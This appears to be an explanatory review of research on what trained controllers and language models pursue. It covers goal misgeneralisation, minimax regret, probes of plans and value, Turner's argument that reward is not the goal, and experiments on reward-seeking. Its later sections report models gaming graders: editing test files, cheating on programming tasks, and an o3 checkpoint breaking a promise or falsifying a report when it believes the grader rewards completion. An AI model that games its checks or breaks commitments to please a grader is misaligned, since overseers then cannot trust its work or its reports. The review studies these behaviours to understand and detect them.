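Many controllers train on several tasks in turn, so their behaviour in new situations may depend on more than the latest reward. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tested this in simple mazes with 298 controllers, each a convolutional network with 4.8 million parameters.

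In each training stage, the maze contained a goal object with a fixed colour (red, blue or black) and shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring). The controller received a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for each step that did not reach it. A stage lasted three million steps of PPO. Some controllers trained on one goal and others on two in succession. Some mazes also contained a second object that had no effect on the reward.

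The researchers then put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the controller reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes absent from the training goals, with 100 attempts per pair.

The controllers could have behaved erratically, because training had never rewarded a choice between two such objects. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each controller and turned the difference between two scores into a probability of choice, as a reward model does with two answers. They fitted the scores to three quarters of a controller's choices and predicted the rest. Leaving out near-ties, the scores identified the preferred object 89.7% of the time. The preferences were therefore fairly consistent, and they followed several patterns:

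- Shape usually influenced choices more than colour did, and crosses had the strongest effect. There were exceptions: a controller trained on red diamonds preferred red objects much more strongly than diamonds.
- Preferences from the first stage persisted. After training on blue diamonds and then red crosses, a controller still sought blue objects and diamonds.
- A feature shared by both goals became more attractive, and the new feature in the second goal gained less. After red diamonds, training on red crosses strengthened the preference for red but created only a weak preference for crosses.

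In the last case, a controller that already heads for red objects earns reward as soon as the second stage begins, so training puts less pressure on it to learn about crosses. The learning curves are consistent with this. Performance usually dropped when the goal changed, but it did not drop in some cases where the controller already sought a feature of the new goal.

The preference for shape may be specific to these images and networks. Langosco and colleagues' maze controller chose colour over shape.

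### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young's method, latent policy gradients, predicts a controller's choices from its training history alone. It replaces the network with ten numbers, w, and gives an object with features φ the value:

v = φ · Sw

The matrix S determines how quickly each feature gains value and how training on one feature affects others. In a maze with one object of value v, the predicted probability of reaching it is p = eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ). The method simulates each training stage by changing w to increase p + τh(p), where h is the entropy of reaching or not reaching the object and τ sets its weight. If a stage has no second object and runs to completion, the goal's value settles at 1/τ.

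The second stage starts from the values left by the first, and each change to w is just large enough to bring the new goal's value to 1/τ. The table shows the results of this rule for three training histories, using the published estimates of S and τ. For simplicity, all values start at 0 and each stage runs to completion.

| Training goals | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
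| Red cross | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

The first two controllers assign the same value, 1.43, to a red cross, so training on red crosses would not distinguish them. But given a choice between a black cross and a red ring, the first would tend towards the cross and the second towards the ring.

The researchers estimated one set of 57 parameters for all 298 controllers and compared the full method with simpler versions. Prediction error is the KL divergence between the observed and predicted outcomes, so lower is better. For the middle column, they estimated the parameters from controllers with one training stage and used them to predict outcomes for controllers with two.

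| Version | Error, all controllers | Error, one stage to two | Preferred object correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.151 | 0.185 | 87.7% |
| Ignores the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.202 | 87.1% |
| No effects between features | 0.177 | 0.207 | 84.2% |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 | 77.3% |
| Equal chance for each outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | – |

Ignoring earlier training lowers accuracy by about ten percentage points. The order of the stages adds little on average, although it can change individual preferences considerably. When Brown and Young tested the method on controllers they had left out of the estimation, the error rose only to 0.153, so the method had not simply memorised the data.

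For the choice between objects alone, accuracy fell from 87.7% to 79.0%. The researchers calculated the lower figure by removing the attempts that reached neither object and rescaling the remaining frequencies. The study covers only one kind of network, one algorithm and one maze task, with a single training run for each history. It does not show that the same rule would predict the preferences of a large language model.

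### Minimax regret

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) propose a way to correct the goal a controller learns. Their method searches for situations in which the current policy performs far below what is possible, and concentrates training on them.

Suppose the sign hangs away from the beacon in one of 1,000 training buildings, and the best possible return in each building is 1. A robot that always drives to the sign gets 1 in 999 buildings and 0 in the other, an average of 0.999. If training stops once the average is within 0.01 of the best possible, it can easily stop at this policy. In use, the robot may face only buildings where the sign hangs away from the beacon, and its average return would then be 0.

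Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove the general case. Training can accept a policy that fully pursues the wrong goal if the share of training situations in which the two goals call for different behaviour is no larger than the shortfall in average reward that training tolerates. Maximising average reward therefore permits this failure even when the training data contain some evidence against the wrong goal.

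Regret is the shortfall in one situation θ:

regret(π,θ) = max_π′ V(π′,θ) − V(π,θ)

The goal of minimax training is a policy whose largest regret is as small as possible. The robot that follows the sign has a regret of 1 in the unusual building, however rare that building is. An adversary, the part of the program that picks training situations, can keep presenting that building until the robot learns to go to the beacon.

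The second theorem is that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its average return in use is within ε of the best possible, whatever mixture of the available situations it meets. This requires that the policy can observe the whole situation, that the adversary can find the situations where the goals lead to different behaviour, and that the reward is correct in those situations.

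The researchers tested the idea in three grid worlds. In the first, cheese was usually in the top left corner, and in the second, it usually lay on a dish. The third was a version of the keys-and-chests game. Policies trained in the ordinary way on randomly drawn levels learned the wrong goal until levels that separated the intended goal from the wrong one made up about 10% of training in the corner and key tasks, or about 1% in the dish task.

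One regret-based method kept the levels with the highest estimated regret and trained on them again. Another, ACCEL, also made random edits to those levels to produce similar ones. In the corner task, both methods learned the right goal when 1% of levels distinguished it from the wrong one. ACCEL performed well in all three tasks even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals, provided a separate program calculated the best possible return for each level.

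That calculation is rarely possible in practice, so researchers usually use the highest return the controller has achieved on the level in place of the best possible return. If the best possible return is 1 but the controller has never achieved more than 0.2 and still averages 0.2, its estimated regret is 0 instead of 0.8. In the key task, levels with few chests rarely gave high returns by chance, so the estimate was too low, and ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training.

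The methods also failed when levels that separated the goals were too rare for the adversary to find. The edits in the main experiments could not turn an ordinary level into one of these. When the researchers allowed edits that could, controllers trained with ACCEL could learn the right goal even if none of the original levels separated the goals. This approach requires designers to know how to make such edits, but not which wrong goal the controller has learned.

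### More varied training

The simplest remedy is to vary the features that coincide with the reward. In Langosco and colleagues' coin game, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. Shah and colleagues found that when training attempts lasted 100 steps instead of 25, the controller got enough experience without monsters to stop collecting useless shields.

Training on more levels does not help if the relevant feature is the same in all of them. The 100,000 levels in the repeat of the coin experiment had varied obstacles, but the coin was always on the right. The controller learned from this variety to navigate new levels, so it became better at reaching the right side even when the coin was elsewhere.

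Designers therefore must anticipate which features might change. Moving the red sign around the training buildings stops it from being a reliable guide to the beacon, but a door that is always blue could still mislead the robot. Shah and colleagues point out that many conditions stay fixed throughout training without anyone noticing. They imagine an assistant that learns, before a pandemic, to book restaurants for its user's social meetings, and keeps booking them during the pandemic, when she would prefer video calls.

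A controller could also keep several policies that fit the training data and ask a person what to do when those policies choose different actions. In the new building, one policy would head for the sign and another for the beacon, so the robot would stop and ask. Shah and colleagues warn that requiring all the policies to choose the same action may make a controller too cautious to be useful. The method also works only if at least one of the policies has learned the intended goal.

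## What trained networks represent: plans, expected success and the grader

In the coin and maze experiments, researchers inferred a controller's goal from its behaviour in new situations. Researchers can also examine what the network computes while it acts. A network produces long lists of numbers, called hidden states, as it turns an observation into an action. Researchers often train a probe, a small separate model that predicts some property from the hidden states, such as which way a robot will turn next.

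### Plans in a Sokoban controller

AlphaZero and MuZero plan with a search program that runs alongside the network. A network trained without such a program, or any explicit model of its environment, might learn to plan within its own layers. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for such planning in a controller that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a character pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The character cannot pull a box back, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. They define planning as forming sequences of possible future actions, evaluating them by their predicted consequences and acting on the result.

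The network has three layers, and each layer updates its hidden state three times before every move. Each layer holds 32 numbers for each of the 64 squares. The probes used the numbers at one square to predict the direction from which the character would next enter that square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". The correct answers came from what the controller did in the rest of the attempt.

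The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 attempts and tested them on another 1,000. Comparison probes trained on the board itself did far worse, so the controller's hidden states contained information about its future moves that a simple probe could not extract from the board.

Across the whole board, the probes' predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some examples a route grew forwards from a box, in others it grew backwards from a target, and several routes could grow at once. This resembles bidirectional search, which looks for a route from both ends until the two halves meet. In other examples, the network replaced an obvious but unworkable route with a longer one, or assigned a box to a different target. These are selected examples, so they do not show that the network always works this way.

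Bush and colleagues also made the character stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 attempts, which gave the network 15 extra updates. Over these updates, the plan that the probes read from the hidden states matched the controller's later moves more closely. The extra time also helped the controller solve more levels, which a closer match alone would not guarantee. Among versions of the network saved early in training, those whose hidden states predicted future moves well also gained more from the pause.

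To find out whether the controller used these plans, the researchers changed them. A probe has a list of 32 weights for each possible answer, and adding that list to the hidden state at a square pushes the network towards representing that answer there:

g′ = g + w

Here g is the hidden state at the square and w is the list of weights. Each test level had a short route, which the controller normally took, and a long one. The researchers added "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the controller then solved the level by the long route. The table compares success rates over 200 levels of each kind with those for random vectors of similar length.

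| Layer changed | Character's route, probe | Character's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The effect of a random vector varied widely, so a disturbance unrelated to the plan can sometimes divert the controller too. The probes' vectors were much more reliable, except for the box's route in the first layer, where the difference was smaller. In the published examples, the plan in the hidden states also switched to the long route after the change.

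This network's layout suits Sokoban because each position in its layers corresponds to a square on the board. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in another type of network and in a small version of *Pac-Man*, but they leave open whether a generic network would learn to plan in a generic environment. The plans also do not show whether the controller aims to get boxes onto targets or to get the reward for doing so, because the two always coincided.

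### Expected success in language models

A policy network does not have to estimate its own chance of success. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, give a reason to look for such an estimate anyway. With an entropy bonus, the ideal policy follows the softmax rule, which can be rewritten as:

log π(a|s) = [Q(s,a) − V(s)] / T

The action probabilities therefore reflect differences in value between actions but not the overall level of value, as in the corridor example. A policy could be ideal without representing how well it will do, so only experiments can show whether language models represent how well they will do.

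Xu and colleagues used TD learning to train a probe to predict from one layer's hidden state whether a model's answer would be correct. They then removed the coordinates of the hidden state to which the probe gave the least weight. With less than 1% of the coordinates left, the probe predicted about as well as before. The researchers call the remaining coordinates "value neurons".

The probe's predictions were only moderately accurate when the model had read the question but not yet started its answer. Given one question the model would answer correctly and one it would get wrong, the probe scored the first higher 67% of the time, averaged across four models and two sets of questions. Guessing would give 50%, and using only the length of the question gave 62%. For the smallest model, question length was the better predictor on both sets. At the end of the answer, the probe's figure was mostly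 above 80%.

A second probe predicted TD errors within an answer. The researchers stopped each answer after every paragraph, had the model complete it several times and used the share of correct completions as the value at that point. For example, if 2 of 8 completions are correct before a paragraph and 6 of 8 after it, the TD error is +0.5 without discounting. Again, a small share of the coordinates was enough to make the prediction. In one example, a single coordinate peaked when the model found a key step, and in another it dipped when the model made a logical error.

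These predictions helped choose between continuations. At the end of each paragraph, the model wrote four candidates for the next paragraph, and the program kept the one with the highest predicted TD error. Average accuracy on mathematics problems across three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for a random choice among the candidates and 67.3% for the best alternative method.

Xu and colleagues also set the top 1% of value neurons to zero in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. When they set the same number of random coordinates to zero instead, accuracy averaged 74.6%. In a separate comparison, removing value neurons from one layer lowered accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks by 16 to 40 percentage points. Accuracy on two tests of factual recall changed by less than 4 points.

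The researchers describe this evidence as preliminary. The value neurons may overlap with coordinates that have unusually large values, and removing those could disrupt the network whatever they represent. Factual questions also need only short answers, so damage has less chance to build up.

### A baseline from the policy's own hidden states

Instead of PPO's critic or GRPO's group average, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, take the baseline from the policy's hidden states. Their method, POISE, needs only two answers per prompt, so a batch of the same size can cover more prompts. They derived how this affects the variance of an update:

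variance = (Σ_w + mΣ_b) / B

B is the number of answers in the batch, and m is the number per prompt. Σ_w is the variation between answers to the same prompt, and Σ_b is the variation between prompts. If Σ_w is 9 and Σ_b is 1, going from eight answers per prompt to two lowers the variance by 35%, provided the baseline stays equally good. A group average over only two answers is much less reliable, so POISE needs another source for its baseline.

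For each prompt, the method works as follows:

1. The model writes two answers, and the grader scores both.
2. A linear probe reads the average hidden state near the end of the prompt and near the end of the reasoning, along with measures of how uncertain the model was about its tokens. It predicts the model's average reward on that prompt.
3. The prediction from the second answer becomes the baseline for the first, and the other way round.
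4. Training updates the policy with a clipped objective like PPO's. The probe then trains on the new answers and a buffer of recent ones.

The exchange in step 3 is necessary because a baseline must not depend on the answer it is used to judge. Suppose the first answer is correct and the second is wrong, and the probe predicts 0.4 from the first and 0.3 from the second. The first answer's advantage is then 1 − 0.3 = +0.7, and the second's is 0 − 0.4 = −0.4.

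In a preliminary test on models of up to 120 billion parameters, the probe was often more accurate than a critic as large as the policy. The comparison favoured the probe because only the probe could use a complete answer and the token uncertainties. Choi and colleagues also report that, with the same computing budget, POISE trained two models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters, to better results than an improved version of GRPO. However, like GRPO, POISE gives every token in an answer the same advantage.

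### What a successful probe leaves open

A probe can find information that the network never uses. If a clock is visible in the delivery robot's camera images, a probe may read the time from the hidden states even though the time has no effect on the robot's route. A probe may also rely on something that is only correlated with the property of interest. For example, a probe for expected success could be relying on question length, because long questions tend to be hard. In POISE, the training program uses the probe's estimate, but the model may not use it when writing an answer.

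Researchers can test whether a network uses a representation by changing it and checking whether behaviour changes as they predicted. The Sokoban experiment meets this standard well, because the researchers chose a route and the controller usually took it. Removing the value neurons is a weaker test, since many kinds of damage would lower accuracy. A stronger test would raise the represented chance of success at a chosen point and look for a specific effect, such as the model checking its work less often.

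A network can use an estimate of its reward without pursuing reward. For example, a delivery robot that aims to deliver the parcel could decide when to call for help by estimating its chance of reaching the beacon.

### Turner's argument that reward is not the goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reward shapes a network's computations but does not necessarily become what the network pursues. He calls a system a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward.

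Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Training then strengthens the computations that produced this behaviour, such as recognising rubbish and grasping it. If the robot did not think about the button when choosing its actions, there were no such thoughts for training to strengthen.

The robot may later learn what the button does. It could then predict that if it pressed the button itself, it would be trained to press buttons instead of clearing rubbish. A robot that pursues clean rooms would therefore have a reason to leave the button alone.

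One objection is that training selects networks that obtain a lot of reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, as the red sign did in the delivery robot's training. He adds that evolution selected for reproductive success, but humans do not mainly pursue it.

Some learning algorithms have been proven to find the policy with the highest return. According to Turner, these proofs do not apply in practice because they require the controller to try every action, and a real controller that did so would soon destroy itself. A controller that has never tried to seize its reward button has not learned how much reward that would bring.

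Turner allows for exceptions. He expects generally intelligent systems to have some weaker motives concerned with reward. He also notes that training on many different tasks could strengthen thoughts about reward, because they would be useful in every task, while a skill such as solving mazes is useful in only one. In 2023 he added that the essay covers only policy gradient methods without a model of the environment.

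### Three ways that training could produce pursuit of reward

Many controllers fall outside that limit. The online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites AlphaZero, which searches for moves with high predicted value, and programs that sample several answers and return the one a reward model scores highest. Such a system pursues predicted reward by design. If its predictor has learned that pressing the reward button brings a high return, the system will press it. Turner's point about exploration still matters, because the predictor has to learn this from experience or infer it from similar situations.

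Another contributor argues that even a policy gradient method, which has no aim of its own, can produce a network that pursues reward. Suppose a network chooses between two levers, one of which gives a reward of 1 and the other 0, and the rewards sometimes swap. A simple network that receives no input learns to choose the left lever, and it keeps choosing left if the rewards swap after its weights are frozen. A network with memory that receives its past rewards as input can learn to change levers after a few failures, and it still does this when its weights are frozen.

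This is a strong argument against the idea that policy gradient training can produce only fixed habits. It does not separate reward from the task, because the task with the levers is to obtain reward. Receiving rewards as input is also not always enough. Shah and colleagues' controller for the coloured spheres observed its rewards but kept following a partner that led it to penalties.

The argument from selection is stronger when the grader makes mistakes. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) argue that working out what the grader rewards is a strategy that earns high reward in almost any training environment. If the grader always rewards the intended behaviour, training cannot distinguish a model that follows the grader from one that does what the developers want. But if the grader sometimes rewards something else, the model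 that follows the grader earns more, so training favours it.

Selection by reward can overcome earlier training. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a 20-billion-parameter model to follow written rules, including rules against causing harm and gaming evaluations. When they then rewarded the model for breaking those rules, it learned to cheat on programming tasks. It also learned to answer harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. It learned this more slowly at first than the original model did, but by the end of training it answered them nearly as often.

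In 92% of these harmful answers, the model's written reasoning included an argument that its rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model after the same training. The reward changed the model's behavior, but the reasoning does not suggest that the model had simply replaced its rules with pursuing reward.

Turner argues that reward hacking does not settle the dispute. In most known cases, a model finds an unintended way to pass, such as writing the expected test results into its code. This raises the reward but does not show that reward is the model's final aim. Even a written statement such as "to get higher reward" is ambiguous. It could loosely mean "to do well", imitate texts about AI, or describe reward as either a step towards some other goal or a real final aim.

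Turner now considers the pursuit of reward more likely than he did in 2022. He had assumed that a network would develop other motives before it learned about reward. But a language model learns about rewards and graders from text before reinforcement learning begins, so that training could strengthen reasoning about them from the start.

### Signs that language models represent the grader

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI, collected evidence that this happens. They define reward-seeking as how far a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. In their targeted tests, two checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 reasoned explicitly about a grader in 30% to 32% of attempts, and their final action was aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%.

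A model can represent its grader without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Anthropic also steered Claude Fable 5's internal activity away from its representation of the grader. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, so the model was apparently using the representation.

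### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

A direct test of reward-seeking is to change what a model believes its grader rewards and see whether its behaviour changes. The simplest way would be to state the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model may recognise this as a test. In one transcript, a model sided with users because it thought the graders would reward that. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the beliefs by further training:

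1. A language model writes about 4,600 documents, such as news articles and company memos, that describe the grader's preference as fact. It writes a similar set about a different preference held by users or by the developer's leadership. The documents never describe how AI models respond to these preferences.
2. One copy of the model trains on documents in which the grader prefers option f and the leadership prefers the opposite.
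3. Another copy trains on documents with the two preferences exchanged.
4. Both copies attempt the same tasks, and the researchers compare how often each one chooses f.

The documents have to describe two conflicting preferences because, in early experiments with only one, models inferred that others would like the same style of code as the grader. A model whose goal was to please users might then follow the grader's preference as a way of pleasing them.

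If R is the rate at which a copy chooses f, the basic measure is:

gap = R(grader prefers f, leadership the opposite) − R(leadership prefers f, grader the opposite)

A positive gap means behaviour follows the grader more than the leadership. For most comparisons, the researchers first converted each rate R to log-odds, log[R/(1 − R)], because a model that already chooses f 98% of the time can't choose it much more often.

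To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right target for all three. On the other three sets of tasks, its results for the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over users. The researchers attribute this to weak training, because the original model already leaned towards the grader. The check is easier than the real problem, since a small amount of extra training may create only superficial preferences.

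### Results on o3 and on models trained to hack

The main tests used four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of o3 that included no safety training. The researchers first used harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover three style choices and every pair among the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law.

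Behaviour followed the grader more strongly as training progressed, on average across 14 sets of programming tasks. The gaps between the other three authorities changed comparatively little, so later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences. The increase was clear on short programming tasks and a test of promise-keeping, but results were mixed on a set of longer programming exercises and one that included ethical dilemmas.

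In the promise-keeping test, a supervisor requires the model to promise not to use a certain file-editing tool. The model can then complete its programming task only by breaking the promise. One copy of each checkpoint had learned from the documents that the grader rewards completing the task, whatever it takes, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. Each rate comes from about 300 attempts.

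| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate without the documents, so they did not make it less honest. Its behaviour changed greatly when the documents said the grader rewards honesty. It then usually kept its promise and left the task unfinished, even though the same documents said the leadership wanted it completed. A drive to finish tasks therefore cannot be the only explanation for its behaviour. The gap was also small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one in a second test, in which the model had to falsify a report to succeed.

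The researchers then tested models that had learned to pass programming tasks by editing the test files. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained them on tasks with this loophole. On short programming tasks with one style choice, the average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for Redwood's version. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so learning this exploit seems to have made both models more responsive to graders in general.

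### Limits of the evidence on reward-seeking

Evidence for the rise during training comes from a single run of one model family, and the checkpoints are not the o3 that OpenAI released. Safety training might have reduced the effect, or taught the model to follow the grader only where it predicts a check. Most of the tasks were short and simple, while the greatest concern is about models that work for long periods with little supervision.

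The method assumes that the documents change only the intended beliefs. Højmark and colleagues did not broadly compare the models before and after this training, so other changes could contribute to the gaps. Later checkpoints might also learn the documents better, or have more chances to recall them because they reason for longer. The researchers examined these explanations and found that none adequately accounted for the rise.

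In one transcript, the late checkpoint writes that the leadership treats a broken promise as a serious failure and that the grader will check only the tests, then breaks its promise. This transcript was selected as an illustration, so it shows that such reasoning occurs but not how often, and the measured rates do not depend on it.

The test does not show why a model follows the grader. The model may value the grader's approval as an end in itself, the kind of motive Turner doubts will dominate, or as a means to something else, such as preventing developers from changing its weights. To tell these motives apart, researchers would need a situation in which the model believes that the grader still gives scores but that the scores can no longer affect anything else it values.
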